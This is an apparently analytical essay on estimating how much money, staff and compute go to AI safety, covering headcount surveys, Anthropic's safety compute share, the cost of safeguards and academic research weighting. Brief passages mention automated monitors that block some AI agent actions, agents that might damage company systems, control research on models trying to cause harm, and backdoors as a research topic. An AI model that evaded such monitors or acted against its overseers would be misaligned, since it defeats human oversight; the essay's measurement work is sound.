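| Hilton, January 2023 | FTEs working directly on existential risk from AI | 400 | 6.8 |
| Hilton, with complementary roles | The same, plus support staff | 1,200 | 5.8 |
| McAleese, September 2025 | FTEs at organisations known for AI safety | 1,100 | 5.9 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | People working on major AI risks, at any organisation | 3,000 (assumed) | 5.0 |

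Hilton counted only work on preventing existential catastrophe. McAleese's technical list is broader in practice, since it includes research on jailbreaks and robustness that also helps against misuse. 80,000 Hours also includes people outside the organisations on such lists, and gives its figure in people rather than FTEs. If 3,000 people spent half their time on these risks, that would be 1,500 FTEs, not far above McAleese's figure. 80,000 Hours hasn't published a breakdown, so readers can't tell how much of the gap is due to part-time work.

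### Support staff, part-timers and fellows

In principle, each part-time worker counts as the share of the year they spend on safety. These shares are rarely public, so a range is better than a single number. For the Leverhulme Centre, the range would be 6 to 25.

Whether to include support staff depends on the comparison. 80,000 Hours compares its estimate of a few thousand people working on AI safety with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. Those employees include accountants and office managers. Hilton's figure of 400 mostly excludes such people, so his figure of 1,200 is fairer to compare with a charity's whole staff. McAleese's list mixes research and support work. It has an entry of 20 for MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, and running a fellowship is largely support work.

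Including research fellows could greatly increase the count. AI safety fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the entire field for 2025. Hilton's rule would exclude fellows because they are still learning, but many produce research while they learn, and a year's resource total should include that work.

Counting the time fellows work solves most of the problem. If the average fellowship lasted three months full time, 2,250 fellows would supply about 560 FTEs. Adding these to the 1,100 gives a score of 5.6, compared with 4.9 if every fellow is counted as a full-time worker. A stricter count could also subtract the weeks spent on courses.

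Fellowship graduates don't need to be counted separately, because those who find jobs in the field will appear on an employer's list. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If every programme matched that rate, the class of 2026 would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to the field. The actual number is probably lower, because MATS is unusually prestigious and graduates of short or remote programmes are less likely to stay. Some people also complete more than one fellowship, so there are fewer new researchers than graduations.

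## Estimating what AI companies spend on safety

Grant lists and headcounts leave out most of what AI companies spend on safety. A safety researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI uses computing power that can cost far more than their salary. Companies rarely publish their safety budgets, so outsiders have to estimate them from the number of safety staff, or from the share of compute or published research devoted to safety.

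### Staff and what they cost

The simplest estimate multiplies the number of safety staff by the cost of employing one. By Olson's figure, the leading companies have 373 safety staff. They would cost $187 million a year at $500,000 each, for a score of 5.5, or $746 million at $2 million each, for a score of 4.3. Both costs per person are guesses, and better figures are hard to find. Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, but could separate staff costs only for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, not for Anthropic.

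Staff counts also change when a company reorganises. Google planned to move a team of roughly 90 people who work on AI responsibility from Google DeepMind to the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy in September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). At $1 million per person, the move could cut an estimate of DeepMind's safety spending by up to $90 million a year, even if all 90 people kept doing the same work. A headcount also wouldn't show whether the team became less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models, as some employees feared.

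A newer problem is that AI systems now do much of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and says that an automated AI researcher can also do safety research. When an agent runs an experiment in place of a junior researcher, the company pays for compute instead of a salary. An estimate based on staff will therefore miss more of the work each year.

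### Anthropic's figure for safety compute

Anthropic appears to be the only leading company that has published the share of its compute going to safety. Its September 2026 snapshot covers the week of 13–20 July, when safety research used about 6% of the company's compute for AI R&D. A Chinese news report on the release, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), also gives a safety share of about 12% for the R&D that AI systems carry out. That figure covers only part of the R&D, so multiplying it by the whole R&D budget would overestimate safety spending.

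Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it defined safety research narrowly. It left out dual-purpose work and the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the models that check requests and answers for signs of misuse.

Anthropic also cautions that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a share of compute doesn't measure the whole safety effort. If 10% of a company's researchers worked on safety, and each used a little over half as much compute as a colleague working on capabilities, safety would account for only 6% of the compute. This difference matters a great deal when treating the 6% as a sign of Anthropic's priorities, but less when adding up dollars, because compute that the safety researchers didn't need is not a resource they received. Their salaries still have to be counted separately.

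One week is also a short sample. A big training run that started or finished that week would have changed the share, and a company that publishes a single snapshot can choose which week to show. But compute is easier to check than most inputs. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems to monitor these figures. It regards the measures as prototypes, and companies would need a common method before anyone could compare their figures.

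### From a share of compute to a sum of money

Converting the 6% into dollars requires Anthropic's total compute spending and the share of it that goes to R&D. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note for Epoch AI, that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. One half is a reasonable placeholder for the R&D share, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a roughly even split at OpenAI in 2025 between R&D and inference (running finished models for users).

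> $40 billion × 50% × 6% = $1.2 billion a year

The inputs cover different periods. The spending figure is the July to September total multiplied by four, while the 6% is for one week in July. The figure of one half comes from a different company in a different year, and a figure from Anthropic should replace it as soon as one is available.

Even so, adding this one company's safety compute to the stricter estimate of philanthropic grants for 2026 roughly doubles the total from $1.1 billion and lowers the score from 3.9 to 3.3.

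The compute bill was unusually high that quarter. 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a news brief on Anthropic's financial filing, reports that it was $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. The $9.9 billion includes $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost much more than it would have under a multi-year contract. Revenue was $17 billion, about 47% more than in the previous quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The second-quarter bill was therefore about $5.6 billion.

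| Change to the example | Safety compute per year | Score for that sum alone |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $1.2 billion | 3.8 |
| R&D uses 30% of compute | $0.7 billion | 4.3 |
| R&D uses 70% of compute | $1.7 billion | 3.5 |
| Short-term capacity costs half as much | $0.9 billion | 4.1 |
| Second-quarter spending instead of third | $0.7 billion | 4.4 |

None of these changes moves the score by more than about half a point. Part of the $1.2 billion reflects a rush to rent chips (fourth row), so Anthropic could have done the same safety research for less in a calmer market.

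The estimate also depends on what counts as safety research. In this example, each percentage point of R&D compute is worth $200 million a year, about twice the combined budgets of the British and American government institutes that test AI models. If Anthropic reclassified a few large projects, the estimate could change by more than either government spends on its institute.

The $1.2 billion also looks high compared with the headcounts. Olson's list has 173 safety staff outside OpenAI. Even if almost all of them worked at Anthropic, each would be using about $7 million of compute a year. People who train large models for their experiments could use that much. But the high figure may also mean that many people outside the recognised safety teams do safety research, or that R&D uses less than half of Anthropic's compute.

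### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind seems to have published a comparable share. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate, over the next four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to Superalignment, its new team for aligning superhuman AI.

The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the pledged 20%. An estimate that counted the full pledge would have included compute that the team never received.

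The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of compute and not a share of whatever OpenAI acquired later. If the compute secured by mid-2023 equaled one year's use at the time, a fifth of it spread over four years would be 5% of 2023's use each year. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, the company would spend 27 times as much in 2026 as in 2023, and that year's portion of the pledge would be about 0.2% of the total. If OpenAI had secured ten times as much compute by mid-2023, the share would still be under 2%.

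*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after pausing some frontier training in August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20% to compute use. This figure refers to compute used to monitor models while they work, and is unrelated to the 20% OpenAI pledged for research in 2023. An overhead of 20% means that monitoring uses a sixth of the new total (20 out of 120), and its dollar cost depends on how much of OpenAI's computing it applies to.

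### What companies publish

Research publications are easier to find than budgets. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 posts from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but the DeepMind index starts in 2023.

A Google language model estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the probability of safety to yes or no. He then used spline regression to fit a curve for each company, with 90% confidence intervals, showing how the share of safety work had changed over time.

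The clearest trend was a fall in Anthropic's share. OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly, although much of DeepMind's output was about applications. The companies' intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the study doesn't support a confident ranking. Finke thought that someone who judged Anthropic and OpenAI only by their current output might rate them equally, despite Anthropic's reputation for safety. He also suggested that Anthropic's share might have fallen only because its product teams had started publishing more.

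Readers of the forum version of Finke's study pointed out that it missed many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment site. Some of the decline may therefore come from where the company posts its work. Finke agreed that he would need a second version. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share regardless of how much of its language model work is on safety.

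The most serious bias comes from secrecy. Companies seldom publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, but they are often willing to publish safety work. Finke had expected successful capabilities research to be published after about six months, and the reader replied that this rarely happens. Suppose a company has 100 safety projects and 900 others, and publishes half of the safety projects but only one in twenty of the rest. Outsiders will see 50 safety papers and 45 others, and put the safety share at 53% when it is 10%. If the company's research budget is $20 billion, they would estimate its safety spending at more than $10 billion instead of $2 billion. If Tan is right that companies also keep some alignment research secret, the error would be smaller.

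The study also counts a short blog post the same as a paper that took a large team a year. Finke suggests using preprints and weighting them by the number of authors, which would help account for differences in effort but not for secrecy. Publication shares are therefore a poor basis for estimating spending. The compute disclosure is a better one, although it covers only a single week.

### Safeguards in products

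The compute that Anthropic left out of its 6% may cost more than the compute it included. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and restrictions that a company puts around its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes safeguards at three stages: isolated environments that contain models during research, alignment tests and monitoring when staff use the models, and protection against misuse after release.

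Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents is almost entirely automated. According to 凤凰网, its real-time monitor checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so most serious go to a person. Counting the staff involved would therefore greatly understate the size of the operation.

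Anthropic's classifiers might cost $1.6 billion a year if they used 4% of all its compute, the share that Dean and Larsen chose for their illustrative company. Monitoring could cost $4 billion, over three times the estimate for safety research, if it added a 20% overhead to $20 billion of R&D compute. Both sums are hypothetical, but they show that how safeguards are counted could affect the estimate of a company's safety budget more than anything else in it.

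The argument for counting safeguards, as with other useful work done for commercial reasons, is that once a company has paid for a good filter, donors don't need to. The cost recurs every year, but that isn't a reason to exclude it, since estimates of malaria spending include the medicines that charities buy every year. Some safeguards also go well beyond what customers ask for. Monitoring that adds a fifth to the cost of research does little for a chatbot's sales, although a company has its own reasons to stop agents from damaging its systems.

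One argument against counting the cost of running filters is that many filters exist to block fraud, spam or sexual content, or to protect the company from lawsuits and bad publicity, and these do little to prevent a catastrophe. Another is that running costs rise with sales. If a company doubles its customers, it has to check twice as many conversations, which adds billions of dollars to the resource total even though nobody has learned how to make a better filter. AI safety would then look less neglected just because more people were using chatbots.

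The malaria comparison only partly answers this. More money for medicine protects more children from an existing disease, while much of the extra spending on filters only keeps up with risks that the company's own growth has created.

Counting the running costs would also mean re-estimating solvability as the effect of doubling both those costs and the research. A second check of every conversation would probably catch far fewer dangerous requests than the first.

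A reasonable compromise is to count the cost of *developing* safeguards against catastrophic misuse or loss of control, because that work uses up research opportunities, and to list the cost of running them separately. Including $1.6 billion of running costs would raise the earlier $2.3 billion of grants and safety compute to $3.9 billion and lower the score from 3.3 to 2.8. Companies could make the separate figure much more useful by reporting how much classifier compute goes to guarding against biological weapons, cyber-attacks and similar dangers, and how much to ordinary moderation.

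## Counting university research on related questions

Universities employ far more AI researchers than the safety teams at companies and nonprofits do. Most of these academics never mention AI catastrophes, but some study questions whose answers would help prevent them, such as why a neural network fails on unusual inputs. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much this academic work adds to the efforts of people who set out to make AI safe.

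Leech's argument depends on two overlaps. Some capabilities research also makes today's systems safer, and some work on the safety of today's systems will help people control far more capable ones. Research on transparency, which lets people see more of what a trained system has learned, is an example of both. He notes that it was a core part of 6 of 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

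People dispute the overlap between current and future systems more than the overlap between capabilities and safety. Leech needs to assume only that at least some of today's work carries over to future systems. That assumption looks safer now than in 2020, because the most capable systems still use deep learning, which academics were already studying then.

### From 90,000 researchers to about 200

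Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. He then estimated SR, the share of their work that is relevant to long-term safety:

> SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that is about capabilities.
- S is the share that is about short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing kinds of system.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety.
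- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.

Leech put his own guesses into an online model and warned that readers shouldn't trust the averages it produced. The values here are only illustrative. Suppose there are 90,000 researchers, C is 70%, S is 2%, CS is 5% and SL is 20%:

> from capabilities work: 90,000 × 70% × 5% × 20% = 630
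>
> from short-term safety work: 90,000 × 2% × 20% = 360
>
> total: 990

The relevant share is therefore 1.1%. The 990 could be people who only do relevant research, or the equivalent of 9,900 people who each spend a tenth of their time on it. Since academics also teach, 990 probably overstates the number of FTEs.

Leech also assumed that people who aren't trying to solve a problem contribute less to solving it. He applied an 80% discount, so a year of related academic work counts as a fifth of a year of work aimed at AGI. This reduces the 990 to 198. A review of the field listed about 110 researchers who had published on AI safety in 2019, most of them in or close to effective altruism. Adding 198 to 110 nearly triples the total and lowers the neglectedness score from 7.9 to 7.0.

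Nobody has measured SL or CS, and the result is very sensitive to both. SL multiplies both parts of the formula, so if it were 5% instead of 20%, the 198 would fall to about 50. CS matters because almost two thirds of the 990 come from capabilities research. If only 1% of that research made current systems safer, the final number would be 97.

Leech considered the estimate conservative. He left out companies, social scientists and the best-known university safety institutes, which he had already counted among the dedicated researchers. He also ignored some advantages of academia, including its many senior researchers, its influence on policy and its access to government money.

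### How large the discount should be

Buck Shlegeris, now of Redwood Research, replied that there was perhaps a 30% chance Leech was roughly right about the two groups' contributions. He thought alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would probably not help much with some of its core problems. He estimated that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, and said this implied a discount well above 80%.

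In the illustrative example, if 110 dedicated researchers supply 70% of the value, the whole field is equivalent to about 157 dedicated researchers, and the academics contribute the equivalent of the other 47. There are 990 relevant academics, so each is worth just under 5% of a dedicated researcher, a discount of about 95%. The score then falls by 0.3 points instead of 0.9.

The 95% discount is only as reliable as the estimate of 990 relevant academics. If SL were 5%, there would be about 250 relevant academics, and the same 47 would imply a discount of 81%, almost exactly Leech's figure. Two people can disagree about the discount and still agree about how much academics contribute. The resource total needs only the contribution, so asking for it directly, as Shlegeris did, avoids a chain of guesses, but the answer then rests on one person's impression of a whole field.

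Leech had tried to check his model by listing academic ideas that proved useful for alignment. They included inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave, and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to fool it. Shlegeris counted nine such ideas from two decades. He pointed out that Leech had also named two ideas that the dedicated community produced in a single year and called both more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he knew, so a proper search would find more. He agreed that weighting by value would be better than counting researchers, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's contributions that way.

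Another commenter wondered how much less useful research is when the researcher has never heard of existential risk from AI. It might be 10% less useful or 98% less, which would make the 990 academics equivalent to anywhere between 891 and about 20 dedicated researchers. If the reduction is large, this commenter argued, persuading academics to care about the risk could achieve a great deal.

A single discount also hides differences between subjects. One reply gave the example of formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets a specification. Nobody has written a formal specification of "doesn't manipulate us", so these proofs can't yet rule out manipulation. Another commenter, who worked on bringing AI into hospitals, thought more than 90% of research on explaining AI decisions shows very little about how a model works, because most of it aims to increase users' trust.

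The discount may also grow over time. As AI research branches into more subjects, a smaller share of new work will be close to any particular problem, unless that problem becomes a focus of the field. A commenter who made this argument accepted that earlier academic work had helped alignment considerably, but expected each additional year of it to help less.

### Whether related work changes a ranking

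Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, agreed with Leech's central point but replied that most problems benefit from related work. He said counting such work should lower the priority of AI safety only if AI safety gets an unusually large benefit from it. Another commenter agreed, and said it would be strange to call animal welfare well funded just because many academics study animals.

Todd expected counting related work to have the largest effect on causes that appear very small. It should therefore make AI safety look less neglected compared with climate change, but perhaps not compared with global priorities research, a tiny academic field that studies how to do the most good.

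In the example with an 80% discount, counting academics makes the AI safety total 2.8 times as large. If counting related work added only 20% to another problem's total, AI safety would lose about 0.7 points relative to that problem, unless the solvability scores already allowed for related work. That could reverse a close comparison, but not the 4-point gap that 80,000 Hours looks for.

Leech accepted that uniform spillovers would leave the ranking unchanged, but thought the absolute amount of work still matters. Someone choosing a career, for example, would want to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to enter the field.

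### Papers at the main conferences

Leech predicted that academia would do more safety work over time and might eventually dwarf the dedicated community. In 2026, researchers published data that help to test this prediction. They classified all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019.

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
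|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability (which includes explaining AI decisions), ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper. Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, followed by alignment training with 457.

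The group says the boundary between these classes is fuzzy. A paper on why a model gave a certain answer could be interpretability, which counts as safety, or explainability, which doesn't, and the classification may depend on the wording of the abstract. These cases affect the total, and they also inflate the measured growth if researchers now describe the same kind of work as safety more often than they did in 2019. The group published its instructions to the model and the model's reasoning on each paper, so critics can check individual cases.

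The data also lack a score for each paper's relevance to existential risk. The group wanted to include one, but found that language models judge relevance badly and that people sometimes disagree with each other. The 8.3% therefore includes papers on narrow topics only loosely connected to a realistic danger, and it still needs a discount like Leech's.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* gives one reason for a large discount. Its author, a former trader new to the field, built a database of close to 4,000 papers, mostly by following citations from about 350 known ones. The author judged most of the papers not substantive and blamed an academic career system that rewards novelty and citations. This is one newcomer's opinion, but it matches Shlegeris's view that research done for other reasons contributes little.

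The conference data are most useful for showing who does the work. The group searched the full text of the papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that it could retrieve, only 150 had a link. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, but the dedicated community clearly produces a minority of these papers now. The other 804 come from companies as well as universities. In 2019, 5 of 9 papers had a link, which is too few to conclude much from.

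If each of the 804 papers is worth a fifth of a paper from the dedicated community, together they are worth 161, slightly more than that community's 150. This fits Leech's claim that the two contributions are of the same order of magnitude. With a 95% discount, the 804 papers are worth only 40, and the dedicated community still supplies 79% of the value.

If the same proportions hold for labour, outside researchers would add about 660 FTEs, with the 80% discount, to the 620 technical ones in McAleese's 2025 survey. The whole field would grow from 1,100 FTEs to about 1,760, and the score would fall from 5.9 to 5.5. With the 95% discount, they would add about 170 FTEs and the score would be 5.8. Both additions are probably too large, because dedicated groups publish much of their work as blog posts, reports and preprints rather than conference papers. For example, the conferences accepted only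 nine papers on control, the study of how to use an AI model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

### A broader definition of safety research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publishing, counts a much larger body of work. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, reports about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. The share stayed at about 2% because AI research as a whole also grew quickly.

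ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* counts work as AI safety research if it focuses on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes research on robustness, explainability and bias, but usually not public policy or privacy. ETO deliberately made the definition broad and warns that people with a narrower idea of AI safety may have different research in mind.

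ETO's 2%, which uses a broad definition, and the 8.3% found with a narrower one cover different years, so they don't necessarily conflict. From 2019 to 2022, 0.7% of the conference papers were about safety, and ETO's share for roughly the same period was about three times as high. Part of that gap may come from the choice of publications, since ETO covers journals and applied research as well as the leading conferences.

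ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, wrote rules based on keywords and other clues to label many more, and trained a model on the results. ETO acknowledges that the model sometimes includes irrelevant articles. Because safety research is so rare, even a low error rate could inflate the count substantially. If the model wrongly included one in every 200 irrelevant articles, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the 2%. The data also leave out unpublished research and articles published only in Chinese, which lowers the count.

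ETO's 2% is a reasonable estimate of S in Leech's formula, but this can count some work twice. A paper on robustness may be in the 2% and also count as capabilities research that improves safety, which the formula adds separately. Leaving out the capabilities part avoids this overlap and reduces the 990 to 360, or 72 after the 80% discount. SL may also need to be lower than 20%, because much of the research on bias has little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

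### Counting each university group once

A university group can easily be counted several times in the resource total, through a funder's grant list, a headcount of the field and an estimate of academic research. Suppose a university pays a professor $200,000 a year and Coefficient Giving pays $400,000 for students and computing, so the group costs $600,000. Adding that budget to the funder's grants would give $1 million, which counts the grant twice. If the grant is already in the philanthropic total, only the university's $200,000 should be added.

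The overlap is harder to see when a grant passes through a government agency, as Open Philanthropy's $5 million did at the US National Science Foundation (NSF). NSF named Open Philanthropy as a partner when it announced $10.9 million for safe AI research under that programme. But a university group with one of these awards would probably list the award as government funding, although some of the money came from Open Philanthropy.

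Leech avoided double counting by classing anyone who worked on AI safety at a university, perhaps a third of the dedicated community, as dedicated rather than academic. Double counting is also a risk with McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the survey that found 1,100 FTEs. Its technical list includes 16 active university groups and individual academics, who account for 131 of the 620 FTEs. The largest of these is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20. Leech had used that centre as an example of academic work outside the dedicated community, because it studied many of the same topics without mentioning AGI or alignment. Adding his estimate to McAleese's would therefore count the centre's staff twice.

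The 131 have to be subtracted from the 990 relevant researchers in Leech's formula, because subtracting them from the 90,000 AI researchers at the start would hardly change the result. If the 990 include all 131, 859 remain, which count as 172 dedicated researchers after the 80% discount, instead of 198. The 131 still count in full in McAleese's total.

Papers need a similar rule because their authors often work in different places. ETO's *Documentation* explains that its data count an article by researchers in Texas and Tokyo once for each university. Adding up the universities' counts therefore gives too high a total. The group that classified the conference papers chose one lead organisation for each paper with a link to the safety community. This gives Google DeepMind 42 papers, although its staff helped write 107.

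The group's list of safety organisations may also differ from McAleese's. If a university team is in his survey but not on the group's list, its papers will be among the 804 from outside the dedicated community even though its staff are already in the headcount. Comparing the two lists before combining the figures would reveal this double counting.

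## Weighting resources by quality

Gavin Leech's 80% discount on related university research is a quality weight, meaning how much one unit of a resource contributes compared with one unit of a standard resource. Leech uses dedicated researchers as the standard and gives academics a weight of 0.2. A quality-weighted total is the sum of all the resources, each multiplied by its weight, while a nominal count gives everything it includes a weight of 1.

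Suppose a field has 1,000 FTEs. Of these, 600 have a weight of 1, 300 have a weight of 0.3, and 100 have a weight of 0.05:

> (600 × 1) + (300 × 0.3) + (100 × 0.05) = 695

The neglectedness score rises from 6.0 to 6.3. Even if the 400 people with low weights contributed nothing, it would reach only 6.4.

The best standard is the extra person or dollar the scorer is evaluating, because the score is meant to measure the proportional increase they would make. A newcomer of standard quality adds 1/695, or 0.14%, to this field. A newcomer half as productive adds 0.07%, so the score should be 0.6 points lower for that person's decision.

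Weights matter much more when the low-weight resources are many times larger than the rest. This table shows how much weighting raises the score above its nominal value.

| Size of the low-weight group, compared with the rest | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 times as large | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 100 times as large | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |

A twentyfold disagreement about the weight barely changes the score if the two groups are equal in size, but changes it by two points if the low-weight group is a hundred times larger. This is why people argue about the weight for academic computer science but hardly ever about the one for a think tank with 25 staff.

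### Aim, skill, access and independence

A weight can reflect how well the work is aimed at the problem, how skilled the people are, what models and data they can use, and how free they are from commercial pressure. Leech's discount mainly reflects the first of these. Some headcounts already account for it. McAleese, for example, tried to include only the relevant fraction of each organisation's staff, so discounting that headcount for poorly aimed work would adjust for the same thing twice.

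Access matters most for research on the newest models. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists which areas of AI safety research looked most promising, and one respondent wanted funders to help independent researchers and academic labs work with cutting-edge models. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* also said that academics have trouble getting computing power and data. Theory and policy research needs much less of either.

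Company researchers often have the best access but the least independence. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities in order to meet regulatory standards. This incentive is a reason to give an outside test for dangerous capabilities more weight than the company's own test. It is a much weaker reason to discount a company's new training method, because other people can check whether it works. Giving everyone at a company the same weight is therefore crude.

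If the four qualities are separate, their weights multiply. A researcher with 0.5 for aim, 1 for skill, 0.5 for access and 0.8 for independence has an overall weight of 0.2. Errors multiply too, so someone who sets all four at twice their true values gets an overall weight 16 times too high.

### How unequal research output is

Studies of science as a whole give some idea of how much skill weights could vary. In *Top performers and top journals*, Kwiek and Roszka (2026) cite their earlier finding that the top 1% of Polish scientists produced about 10% of the country's research over three decades, and the top 10% produced about half. By these figures, the average scientist in the top tenth produced about nine times as much as the average scientist outside it.

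Citations are even more concentrated. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026) found in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities* that at leading universities such as Princeton and Cambridge, about 10% of scientists account for 65% of the citations, and the lower half for 3%. They left out anyone with fewer than 500 citations and subtracted 500 from everyone else's total. Career totals are also a poor measure of what each person contributed this year, because a professor near retirement has had decades longer to collect citations than a new lecturer.

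Paper and citation counts reflect more than skill. Kwiek and Roszka describe cumulative advantage, where early success brings recognition and resources that make later success more likely. They also note that citations depend partly on the author's reputation and the journal's prestige. So a scorer who bases skill weights on citations and then adds a separate weight for access would partly count the same advantage twice.

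80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. In its article *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Benjamin Todd calls such differences important but "often oversold". Some of the difference is also visible only after the work is done. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review by Max Daniel and Todd, treats predicting performance as a separate question from measuring it. A count of last year's work can use known results, whereas a donor choosing whom to fund has to predict them.

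If researchers are weighted relative to their field's average, the weights average 1, so 1,000 people still count as 1,000 however unequal they are. The total changes when the newcomer isn't average. With the Polish figures, a newcomer who will perform like the lower 90% joins a field equivalent to 1,800 people like themselves, and the score falls from 6.0 to 5.5.

### Quality-adjusted research years

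The most detailed weights for AI safety come from models that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, commissioned to compare training programmes. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work on adversarial robustness (resistance to hostile inputs), done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity.

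| Adjustment | What counts as 1 | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Type of researcher | Research scientist | Professor 10, engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average machine learning researcher | 10 for an unusually productive one |
| Relevance | Adversarial robustness | Trojans 10, research of limited relevance 0 |
| Productivity | The person's career peak | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
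| Timing | Work done now | 20% less for each year of delay |
| Staying in the field | Certain to stay in AI | The probability of still working in AI |

The models multiply these factors by the hours worked and add up the results over a career of up to 60 years. Funding a talented scientist to work for one year on trojans (hidden behaviours that somebody has planted in an AI model, also called backdoors) costs $500,000 and produces 84 QARYs. Ability and relevance each contribute a factor of ten, and small deductions for timing and productivity bring 100 down to 84. Funding a PhD student to work on trojans for five years costs $250,000 and produces 8.7 QARYs.

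For a resource total covering one year, the discount for delay and the chance of leaving the field should be dropped, since they concern future work. The other adjustments can be applied to people already working. Suppose a field has 100 professors, 300 research scientists, 200 engineers and 400 PhD students, all of average ability, at their peak and working on adversarial robustness. The CAIS weights give:

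> (100 × 10) + (300 × 1) + (200 × 0.1) + (400 × 0.1) = 1,360

The weighted total is larger than the nominal 1,000, and the professors supply 74% of it. The field scores 3.7 for a PhD student thinking of joining, 5.7 for a research scientist, and 7.7 for a professor, who would add ten times as much as the research scientist. A comparison between problems therefore has to use the same kind of person for each one.

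These weights are weakly supported. The post calls its assumptions "first-pass guesses", mostly made second-hand after brief thought and then adjusted for consistency. It also says two plausible views of how relevant different research is could produce estimates of a programme's impact that differ by three orders of magnitude, which would be six points on the 80,000 Hours scale. QARYs cover only technical research and have no separate factor for access to models or independence from companies.

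### What happens when experts rate the work

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to take their survey, and 53 rated at least one of its 105 research areas. For importance, respondents said on a scale of 1 to 5 how much they agreed that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. For tractability, they said whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. An area's "promise" score is the product of its average ratings for importance and tractability.

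Backdoors and data poisoning scored 14.06 and adversarial robustness 9.75, a ratio of 1.4, compared with the factor of ten in the CAIS models. This doesn't show that ten is wrong, because each area had only four raters, and raters can't use a scale of agreement to indicate that one subject matters ten times as much as another. Among the 76 areas with enough answers, the highest promise score was only 4.6 times the lowest.

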